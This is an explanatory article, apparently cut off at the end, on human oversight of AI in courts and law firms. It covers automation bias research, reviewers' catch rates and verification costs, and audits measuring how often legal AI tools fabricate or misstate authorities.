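# Human oversight of AI in courts and law firms, and why users miss its errors

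## What human oversight of AI means in courts and law firms

Human oversight of AI means that a person can examine an AI system's output and accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Courts and law firms rely on it for two kinds of tool. Some judges receive a statistical estimate of a defendant's risk before they decide on release or sentence, and many lawyers now use AI to find authorities, summarise files or draft documents. Both kinds make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision.

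Suppose a lawyer has to sign a brief that was drafted by an AI tool, cites thirty cases and is due tomorrow. Her signature makes her answerable to the court for the whole text, regardless of who or what wrote it. Before she signs, she has to notice that something may be wrong, such as a quotation that fits her argument a little too well. Then she has to find the decision and read it to confirm the error. She also needs enough time, and enough authority in the case, to replace the passage with something sound.

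Any of these can be missing while the others are present. An associate may doubt an argument but lack the authority to cut it, while the partner who has that authority may never have read the cases. Knowledge is hard to supply at short notice. In the survey for Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), one Australian paralegal reported often doubting their own reading of judgments and using AI to confirm it. Someone in that position can hardly check what the tool writes about those judgments.

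Checking also takes time, which is scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' AI rules, describes a lawyer who must decide what to check, keep and redo without figures on where her tool tends to fail at this kind of task. If checking takes a lot of time or effort, she can decline the work, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can verify, redo everything, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. The time and effort needed to establish whether an output is correct is its verification cost. It varies a great deal within one document. A database search shows in about a minute whether a case exists, but the lawyer has to read the opinion to tell whether the brief describes it fairly.

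### Two families of tools

A risk score is a statistical estimate, given to a judge as advice, of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. Two of the best-known instruments in the United States are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS, a commercial product from Equivant. Both are simpler than the term AI suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such scores, reports that the PSA adds up points for nine factors, using weights that appear to be ordinary regression coefficients rounded to whole numbers. Equivant publishes little about COMPAS, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at a similar additive formula.

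Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use symbols to describe the relation between a judge and a tool's score. The tool computes a prediction, f(X), from recorded facts X, such as age, charges and prior record. The judge forms her own prediction, g(X, U, ε), where U stands for informative things she can see that are missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as her fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. She then makes the decision, and may also weigh aims unrelated to prediction, such as deterrence.

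An override is any decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whether or not it is an improvement. A judge may override because of U, which is the best argument for leaving her in charge, or because of ε, which is an argument against it, and the court file will seldom show which it was. Judges often override risk scores, and researchers have little evidence on when this helps.

The second family is generative AI, which responds to requests by producing text, here research answers, summaries and drafts. It includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT and legal products such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. A lawyer could file an AI-generated draft without changing a word, whereas a judge who receives a score still has to decide the case.

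Missed errors seldom harm only the people who oversee these tools, and sometimes do not harm them at all. A judge who follows a wrong risk score may keep a defendant in jail until trial if the score is too high, or release someone who harms a later victim if it is too low. In a law firm, an associate usually runs the tool and a partner signs the work, and the partner may see only clean text that the associate has supposedly checked. A law clerk and a judge can divide the work in the same way. A missed error in a brief can lose the client an argument and bring court sanctions on the lawyer. It also costs the other side money. An Australian lawyer in the Thomson Reuters survey described clearly AI-generated letters, full of errors, from self-represented opponents, and said the firm's client had to pay for complex replies.

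Self-represented litigants have no second reader to check what an AI tool writes for them. In New York, signing a court paper places the same duties on them as on attorneys, but Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-generated legal text. They may also need the tool most, since low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. AI text in court papers is growing. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

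### Appropriate reliance and its two rates

Good oversight means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction call this appropriate reliance. They distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a lawyer can distrust a chatbot and still rely on it by filing text it wrote.

Two rates measure appropriate reliance: the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects or corrects. Suppose three people review 100 answers from a research tool, 90 of them right and 10 wrong.

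| Reviewer | Correct answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Right calls in all (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 81 | 8 | 89 |

The first reviewer accepts every answer, so she keeps all 90 correct ones but provides no oversight. The second overrides all 100 answers. She catches every error, but she gets no benefit from the tool, and 90 of her overrides make matters worse. Total right calls are also a poor measure of oversight, because the first reviewer narrowly beats the third, 90 to 89, even though she lets through ten errors and the third lets through two. The third reviewer still accepts those two wrong answers, which is over-reliance, and discards or redoes nine correct ones, which is under-reliance.

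The figures that offices tend to collect can mislead because of the same arithmetic. New York's bar association has published advice that legal aid organisations track the share of AI outputs a reviewer accepts at first sight. Williams observes that a high share may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the outputs were wrong.

The catch rate a reviewer needs depends on how the work will be used. Catching eight out of ten errors may be enough for a first survey of the case law that nobody outside the office will read. If a brief has ten errors, the same rate leaves two in it, and one invented case can be enough for sanctions.

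The catch rate is harder to define for risk scores. A score that puts the chance of rearrest at 65% is wrong only if, among many defendants with that score, the share rearrested is much higher or lower than 65%, so a single defendant's outcome cannot show an error. Few validation studies compare predicted and actual rates in this way. The outcome is also unknown for defendants the judge detains, since someone in jail cannot miss court as a score might predict.

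Pretrial risk scores leave a good deal of room for error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments that measured how well each separates people who go on to fail on pretrial release from those who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ran from 0.64 to 0.73. Choosing the cutoff between "high" and "low" risk is a value judgment, because lowering it means detaining more people who would have caused no trouble, and raising it means releasing more who will. Two judges may therefore agree on every number behind a recommendation and still disagree about whether it was mistaken.

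### False statements and omissions

A wrong output is easier to define with generative AI, but it comes in two forms that require different checks. A false statement is an error in the AI's text, such as a misquoted source, a holding the court never reached, or a fabricated citation, which refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. An omission is something material that the text leaves out.

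A reader can in principle catch every false statement by checking each sentence against its source, but this method doesn't reveal omissions. If the draft brief relies on five real, fairly described decisions but leaves out a sixth in which the state's appellate court went the other way, the lawyer can verify every citation and quotation and still sign a brief that her opponent will refute. To find the missing case, she has to search the law herself, which is the work she gave to the tool. Williams reports that a New York judge has named a problem of this kind, the neglect of controlling appellate authority, as a major fault of AI-generated filings.

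Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot meet the duty here, even in principle. That is right if the reviewer has only the output to go on, but it may be too strong for reviewers who know the field. A specialist who has argued the same point for years will notice that the leading case is missing because she already knows it. The protection therefore depends on who is reading, and it is weakest for newcomers and self-represented litigants.

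Lawyers have already solved a milder version of this problem. In technology-assisted review, software sorts the documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. Because the set is fixed, people can read a sample of the discarded documents and estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Courts have accepted such estimates for over a decade. A summary of a client's file can partly be checked the same way, since someone could read the file or a sample of its pages. A legal argument can't, because there is no fixed set to sample from.

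Risk scores also leave things out, but more predictably. A judge who knows the nine factors of the PSA knows that remorse is not among them and can consider it separately. Less is public about how COMPAS works, so it is harder for her to tell what its scores omit. The lawyer with the draft brief has no list of what the tool used and what it left out.

### How many lawyers use generative AI, and under what rules

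The amount of text that needs this kind of checking has grown quickly. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey of 512 lawyers in private practice, 30% used AI tools, up from 11% the year before, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). Surveys published in 2026 give figures between 62% and 94%.

Much of that spread probably comes from differences in who ran the surveys and who answered them. The lowest figure comes from a professional body, the State Bar of Texas, whose *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% in 2024. The legal software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025 and found that nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled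 in a Year* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on answers from more than 700 lawyers. The highest figure, 94% of 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom, comes from *Scaling up* by LexisNexis, which sells AI research tools. People interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and some surveys select for them. Thomson Reuters, for example, drew its 1,514 respondents from its own lists and screened out those unfamiliar with the technology. The questions also differ, since some are about generative AI and others about AI in general.

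Research is the most common legal use of generative AI, and it is where fabricated citations arise. In the Thomson Reuters sample, 80% of legal users of generative AI use it for research, 74% for document review and 59% to draft briefs or memos. Many of them use general chatbots. In Texas, 63% of the attorneys who use AI use ChatGPT, and 30% use Westlaw's legal product. New York's court system considers general-purpose tools unsuitable for legal research by its own judges and staff.

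Lawyers are using AI more, but they have not come to trust it more. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), based on responses from 506 attorneys, reports that the share of law-firm lawyers who use AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Among those frequent users, the share with a positive view of it fell from 73% to 51%. In the LexisNexis survey, concern about inaccurate output rose from 57% to 83%. None of these figures measures whether the worried lawyers also check AI output more.

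Policies and training have spread unevenly. Best Lawyers, a company that ranks law firms, found that 95% of US firms with 150 or more lawyers had clear policies on AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo practitioners (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). The 8am survey, as summarised in the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), was bleaker: 43% of firms had no AI policy and no plans for one, 9% had a written policy that they enforced, and 54% neither offered training nor planned to. Law360 found that the share of firm lawyers who had received no training fell from 45% to 34%.

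A written policy is a weak sign that anyone is checking AI output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi from June 2026, a lawyer filed documents with fabricated material even though the law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams points out that the policy didn't specify how much verification this tool and this task needed.

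## Why people miss the errors of systems they depend on

The lawyer in *Withers* filed fabricated material despite a policy that required verification. Plant operators and pilots had the same difficulty decades before legal AI existed, and much of the theory on why people miss a system's errors comes from research on them in a field called human factors. Researchers in that field call the problem automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it.

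In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where a computer handled normal operation and a person stood by in case it failed. Designers who distrusted human operators automated whatever they could and left the operators with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators also had to monitor the computer. A person can't follow a computer that weighs more factors at greater speed, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if a plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the job, the person monitoring it has an impossible task.

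Lawyers have one advantage over plant operators. A brief doesn't change while a lawyer checks it, so with enough time she can read every case it cites. A judge with a COMPAS score is more like the plant operator, because she can't follow the calculation and can only ask whether "high risk" seems acceptable for the defendant in front of her.

In 2019 John Zerilli and his co-authors applied this research to machine learning in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*. They use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident to challenge it. Reliability matters because people stay alert when a tool fails every few minutes but have little reason to keep checking one that is nearly always right.

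### The flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early test of automation bias in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each spent a little over an hour on a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

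Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed which button to press. The aid failed 12 times. Six times it did not announce an event, and six times it displayed an instruction that was inconsistent with the gauges or map. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

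| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no instructions given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 occasions | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The aid's failures to flag events resemble omissions in a legal draft, and its wrong instructions resemble false statements.

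The aid still raised the overall score by five points, because it helped on the 88 occasions when it was right. An office that counted only correct responses would adopt it and never notice that users had become less vigilant. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) nevertheless treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. Students on a basic simulator provide only weak evidence about professional pilots, but Skitka reports that a companion study at NASA found the same bias in two-person crews of pilots.

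Too much trust in the aid can't fully explain the result. In a 2004 review that Williams draws on, John Lee and Katrina See used the word calibration for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They also distinguished trust in a whole system from trust in its separate functions. A lawyer might have good reason to trust a tool with the dates in a deposition but not with appellate authority. The students in the simulator were poorly calibrated because they underestimated the aid. They thought on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

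Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt they could hand responsibility to it followed more (0.66). But they answered these questions after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than why they did it.

### Attention, fluent text and the first answer

People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that after about half an hour, even someone who is trying hard can't effectively watch a display that hardly ever changes. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A lawyer can go through a citation checklist the same way, ticking each box because the previous forty citations were fine.

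The half-hour figure doesn't carry over directly to reading a brief, which is more varied than watching a dial. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review of the experiments by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is more applicable. It concluded that people become complacent, meaning they monitor a system too little, when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not prevent it. An associate checking a brief between client calls is in much the same position as the students in the simulator, who had to control a joystick while they watched the gauges. Her attention is most likely to slip when errors are rare and her other work is urgent.

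Fluent text removes one of the cues that might bring a reviewer's attention back. A partner who reads a junior's draft can treat a muddled paragraph or a missing page number as a sign that the junior was struggling. An AI draft tends to look equally polished where it is right and where it is wrong, and a fabricated citation can come with plausible party names, a volume number, a page and a year. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls could compensate for a fault and so hide it until it was beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

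In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) attributes much of lawyers' over-reliance on generative AI to its persuasive, human-like prose. She argues that language models favour fluency over factual accuracy because they work by predicting the next piece of text. Her explanation is plausible, but she infers it from how the tools work and did not test it on readers. A database search can expose a fabricated citation in a minute, but fluent prose can remove the reader's reason to run one. The effect should be strongest on readers who don't know the field, such as a tax lawyer asked to sign an immigration brief.

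An AI tool's answer can also shape a person's own judgment. Psychologists call this anchoring, the disproportionate influence of an early piece of information on what people conclude afterwards. One way to measure it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose a judge estimates a defendant's chance of missing court at 30%, sees a score of 50%, and settles on 40%. She has moved 10 of the possible 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

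In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how AI advice affected 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. In each round, they had limited time for half the images. In the statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned a correct initial judgment. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it increased the weight of the advice and made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI.

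A high weight of advice does not prove bias, because moving halfway towards an independent adviser is usually sensible, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. The AI also improved the experts' accuracy overall. The 7% of reversals are better evidence of harm, and they occurred among people who had already judged the same images themselves.

A lawyer who starts with an AI answer has not first formed her own judgment. If she asks whether a claim is out of time and the tool gives a limit of two years, she may read the cases with that number in mind and miss the exception that applies to her client. The answer probably influences her most when she is short of time and has no view of her own. A judge who receives a risk score usually also has the file and the parties in front of her, and often has her own view, which may partly explain why judges override scores as often as they do.

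### Lost skill, costly checks and other reviewers

To catch a tool's errors, a person needs the skill that the tool replaces. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. Knowledge of how to run a plant also develops only through practice, with feedback on what worked. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

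Bainbridge's argument can be extended to junior lawyers. A partner who has read cases for twenty years may sense that a quoted holding goes further than that court would have gone. An associate who has used AI for research since her first week may never develop that sense, and the gap should widen as the tool takes over more of the work. Bainbridge drew on studies of industrial control, so her work doesn't show that this happens to lawyers. The lower reliance of experienced pathologists is consistent with the extension, though experience could matter for other reasons.

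From the first day, people who rely on an automated system also lack the understanding that comes from doing the work themselves. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A lawyer who has researched an argument herself has a similar understanding of it, including which authorities she rejected and why. If she receives a finished draft, she has to build that understanding before she can judge what the draft leaves out.

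Checking an AI's draft can take as long as writing it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. When checking is difficult, people may also be more likely to skip it. Researchers have mostly linked automation bias to handling several tasks at once, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it also appears in people with a single task, and that the complexity of verifying the output may contribute. In legal work, omissions are the hardest errors to check for, since the lawyer usually has to repeat the research to find them.

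Offices often respond to these weaknesses by adding another reviewer. If two people each independently caught 60% of errors, together they would catch 84%. Skitka's second experiment gives reason to doubt that a second reviewer helps this much. In it, 144 students flew the simulator either alone or in pairs, with one student as pilot, the other as co-pilot, and both responsible for monitoring. The pairs did no better than students working alone. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events on which the aid was silent and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

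Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published this study in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. One explanation for the missed errors is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. But the experiment can't establish that each student was relying on the other, because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and may have been busy.

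The same experiment tested three kinds of warning. Telling students that they must verify every instruction from the aid made no reliable difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. A rule that lawyers must verify AI output resembles the first warning, which made no reliable difference.

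Law firms divide work in ways that make errors easier to miss. An associate may assume that the partner will read the cases, while the partner assumes that the associate has done so, and local counsel signs because two colleagues already have. The risk is greatest when nobody has said who checks what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight by researchers from several disciplines, argues that organisations have to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. Those people also need enough understanding to recognise an error and enough control to act on it. Otherwise, oversight may give an illusion of control, because the person responsible lacks the means to prevent harm.

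### An invented example with 60 citations

A more accurate tool reduces errors in the draft, but it may also make the reviewer less careful. In an invented example, a brief has 60 citations. With Tool A, 20% of them are wrong, and the reviewer, who expects trouble, catches 90% of the errors. With Tool B, only 2% are wrong, so she relaxes and catches 30% of the errors.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
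| Citations in the brief | 60 | 60 |
| Share that are wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong citations in the draft, on average | 12 | 1.2 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong citations filed, on average | 1.2 | 0.84 |

The average number of wrong citations filed is the number of citations, times the error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer misses. For Tool A that is 60 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 1.2. For Tool B it is 60 × 0.02 × 0.70, or 0.84. Tool B makes a tenth as many errors, but the client's brief contains only 30% fewer. If the reviewer had stayed as careful as she was with Tool A, the average would have fallen to 0.12.

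A tool of intermediate accuracy can lead to more filed errors than Tool A. If it errs on 5% of citations and the reviewer again catches 30% of the errors, she files 2.1 wrong citations on average. She would have to catch 60% to match Tool A. Tool B can't do worse than Tool A, because its drafts contain only 1.2 errors on average before anyone checks them. Zerilli and his co-authors argue that, with some exceptions, people should not use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. Once a tool is good enough, a supervisor's inattention does little damage.

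The averages also don't show how many briefs are affected. If errors occur independently, about 70% of briefs written with Tool A contain at least one wrong citation when filed, compared with 57% for Tool B. If errors cluster in a few difficult briefs, fewer clients are affected, but each is worse off.

The example counts only wrong citations, so it ignores omissions. It also assumes that the reviewer never replaces a correct citation with a wrong one and that all errors are equally easy to catch. That last assumption is doubtful, because a better tool may improve mainly by inventing fewer cases, while still misdescribing real ones. The remaining errors would then be harder to catch, and the catch rate would fall even if the reviewer worked just as hard. But an office that ran every citation through a database would catch nearly all the invented cases, even if its staff were bored.

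The evidence is weakest on how much vigilance drops. Skitka's first experiment compared students with and without an aid but did not vary how often the aid failed, so it can't show how quickly vigilance falls as a tool improves. Williams points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. Without data on how often people catch failures, nobody can say whether a real office catches closer to 90% or 30% of them.

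### When a check pays for the lawyer

A reviewer may also skip a check because it isn't worth her while. Let p be the probability that a citation is wrong, L the loss that she personally expects if she files a wrong one, and k the cost of a check that would reveal the error. She gains from the check only if

p × L > k

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the check takes five minutes of her time, worth $25, and that a wrong citation costs her $1,000 on average. This average is well below the cost of a serious sanction because opponents and judges overlook many errors. A check saves her an expected $200 with Tool A but only $20 with Tool B, so it is worth her time only with Tool A. She may therefore stop checking when the firm buys the better tool, even if she is attentive and well informed.

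Her calculation leaves out the losses of the client and the opponent, and the time the judge's staff spend looking for a case that doesn't exist. If these losses come to another $2,000 per wrong citation, the check with Tool B is worth an expected $60 to everyone in total, and it should happen. Economists call such losses externalities. Court sanctions bring part of them back into the lawyer's calculation by raising L, but only if somebody notices the error.

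Fee arrangements also matter. A lawyer who bills by the hour may be able to charge the client for checking the AI's output, while a lawyer on a fixed fee pays for it herself. A judge who uses a risk score may personally lose more from one kind of error than the other. The public may blame her if she releases someone against a high score and that person commits a serious crime. But if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, the defendant bears the loss and nobody can prove she was wrong.

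Incentives can't fully explain whether lawyers check their work, since many do so out of duty even when it is against their own interest. Skitka's first experiment doesn't settle how much incentives matter. The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge and thought it erred about one time in five, so even a small personal loss from a mistake should have made them look. But they were taking part for course credit and lost little by being wrong. An experiment that varied the stakes while holding the aid's error rate fixed would help separate inattention from a lack of reasons to check.

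In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that as AI saves more time in producing legal work, the need for verification grows correspondingly, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He reasons that generative AI is disconnected from reality and opaque, so its output may be false in ways the user can't see. Because lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, they must therefore verify by hand whatever they use.

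If this is right, the usual promise that AI will save time while a human checks its output is close to a contradiction, because checking properly takes up most of the time saved. A lawyer who still saves a lot of time has probably skipped part of the check, and firms that budget for large savings would be pressuring staff to do the same.

The paradox depends on how much effort checking takes compared with producing the work, and some outputs are much easier to check. Suppose a lawyer needs one decision in which a court enforced an unusual clause. Finding it by hand might take an afternoon, but if a tool suggests a case, she can read it in twenty minutes and see whether it helps. If a chronology gives a page reference for each entry, she can look up each date without rereading the whole file. Yuvaraj's claim that the net value is often negligible allows for such cases.

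His argument is stronger for omissions. She can't learn from reading the suggested decision whether a higher court has since overruled it or whether three other judges refused to enforce similar clauses. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, will help with the first question, but she still has to search the case law herself for the second.

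## Tests of legal AI tools: how often they err and how predictably

Lawyers need to know how often an AI tool is wrong, and on what kinds of questions, to decide how closely to check its work. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out through audits, in which they ask a tool a fixed set of questions, compare its answers with reference answers, and score each answer under a written rule. They have to write the rule carefully because a legal answer can be wrong in more than one way.

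### How researchers score an answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for separating wrong, unsupported and incomplete answers. A scorer decides whether an answer is correct and, if so, whether its cited sources support it. The paper's example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| The tool's answer | Source it cites | Score |
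|---|---|---|
| There is such a right | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that recognised it | Accurate |
| There is such a right | *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| There is such a right | None | Incomplete |
| There is no such right | Any or none | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

The second answer reaches the right result but cites a real case that has nothing to do with it. Some companies define hallucination more narrowly and would not count this as one. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

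Under their own rule, an accurate answer that doesn't fully address the question still counts as correct, so it can leave out something material and pass. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter test. Scorers would check whether an authority supports each important claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. They would also consider authorities that the tool left out. This is closer to what a lawyer needs, but it takes more work because somebody first has to find the missing authorities.

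Expert scorers also disagree with each other. In the audit by Magesh and colleagues, a fourth scorer marked 48 answers without seeing the original scores and agreed with them 85.4% of the time. If experts differ on about one answer in seven, a gap of a few percentage points between two tools is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

### The first audits, in 2024

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested general chatbots on US case law. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 14 types of question about them, using more than 800,000 queries. The questions ranged in difficulty from which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion to what its central holding was.

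The researchers could check answers to nine types of question against existing records. On these, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time, although Magesh and colleagues and Williams cite the range as 58% to 82%. The other five types had no reference answers, so the researchers asked each question twice and looked for contradictions, which show that at least one answer is wrong. The chatbots gave contradictory answers to at least 59% of questions about the core legal issue in a case and at least 63% of questions about its holding. The true error rates may be higher, because this test misses mistakes that a model repeats. GPT-4, for instance, tended to answer that a lawsuit had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, when many cases go back to a lower court.

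These chatbots had no legal database to consult. Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. In this method, a tool searches a database and a language model writes an answer from the documents it retrieves. In a 2025 journal article, Magesh and colleagues reported testing three such products in spring 2024 on 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones to suit the result.

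| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools did better than GPT-4 without a database. But a tool can also keep its error rate low by giving fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of articles on legal practice and gave incomplete answers to most questions. Excluding incomplete answers, 46% of its answers were wrong, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. These figures are more useful than the overall error rates to a lawyer who has a full, cited answer in front of her.

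The researchers chose difficult questions, including points on which courts disagree and cases that a later court had overruled, so they don't offer 17% to 33% as an estimate of the error rate in everyday use. But their results do refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

### Error rates in 2026

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI that survey the law of all fifty states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the paper's authors had helped to build, scored 83%.

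The reference answers came from a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling, and they contained errors too. In 181 instances, STARA's answer was yes and the Department's was no. The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of these instances, which raised its accuracy to 92%. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so those tools' accuracy figures of 58% and 64% may be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they supplied.

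*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight experimental systems, rather than commercial products, on questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and a national civil code in French. The researchers split each answer into claims and counted the answer as faulty if it contained any claim that the evidence did not support. Between 8% and 48% of answers were faulty, depending on the system and the law. The best system overall combined keyword search with GPT-5, and its answers were faulty 8% of the time on the civil code and 20% of the time on the GDPR.

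Counting by claim gives a much more flattering result. On the GDPR, only 1.5% of that system's claims lacked support, but an average answer contained about 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one in an answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)^18 ≈ 0.24

This is close to the 20% that Das and colleagues observed. A company could truthfully advertise that over 98% of its tool's claims were supported, even if one answer in five needed correcting. Reviewers also have to look for something rare, since half of the system's 30 faulty answers on the GDPR contained exactly one unsupported claim among sound ones.

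On this evidence, error rates in 2026 range from about one answer in twelve to nearly one in two. We can't tell from these figures whether commercial tools have improved since 2024, because yes-or-no questions about statutes and open questions about case law test different things. The newest model in the study by Das and colleagues was GPT-5, and OpenAI has released several newer models since.

### Why the errors are hard to predict

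Frequent errors would be easier to manage if reviewers knew where to look for them. With an AI tool, reviewers can rely much less on the expectations a partner has when supervising a junior lawyer. The partner expects more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, takes hesitation as a warning, and can assume that the same question will get the same answer the next day.

The difficulty of a question partly predicts whether a tool will err. In the tests by Dahl and colleagues, chatbots did worse on complex questions than on simple ones. But Das and colleagues found that systems often made fewer errors on questions a legal expert would ask than on those a civil officer would ask, although the experts' questions required harder reasoning. One system that used keyword search and a small Llama model gave faulty answers to 72% of the officers' questions on the civil code and 26% of the experts'.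 With a different search method and the same model, the figures were 31% and 36%. The researchers suggest that experts phrase their questions more precisely, which leaves less room for unsupported inference. Tools also make some errors that no lawyer would expect. In the 2024 audit, Westlaw's tool answered that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

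Confidence is a poor warning sign as well. Dahl and colleagues extracted a confidence score for each chatbot answer and compared it with how often such answers were right. The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into bands by confidence, with n answers in a given band, and adds up the result for every band:

expected calibration error = sum of (n ÷ N) × |share correct − average confidence|

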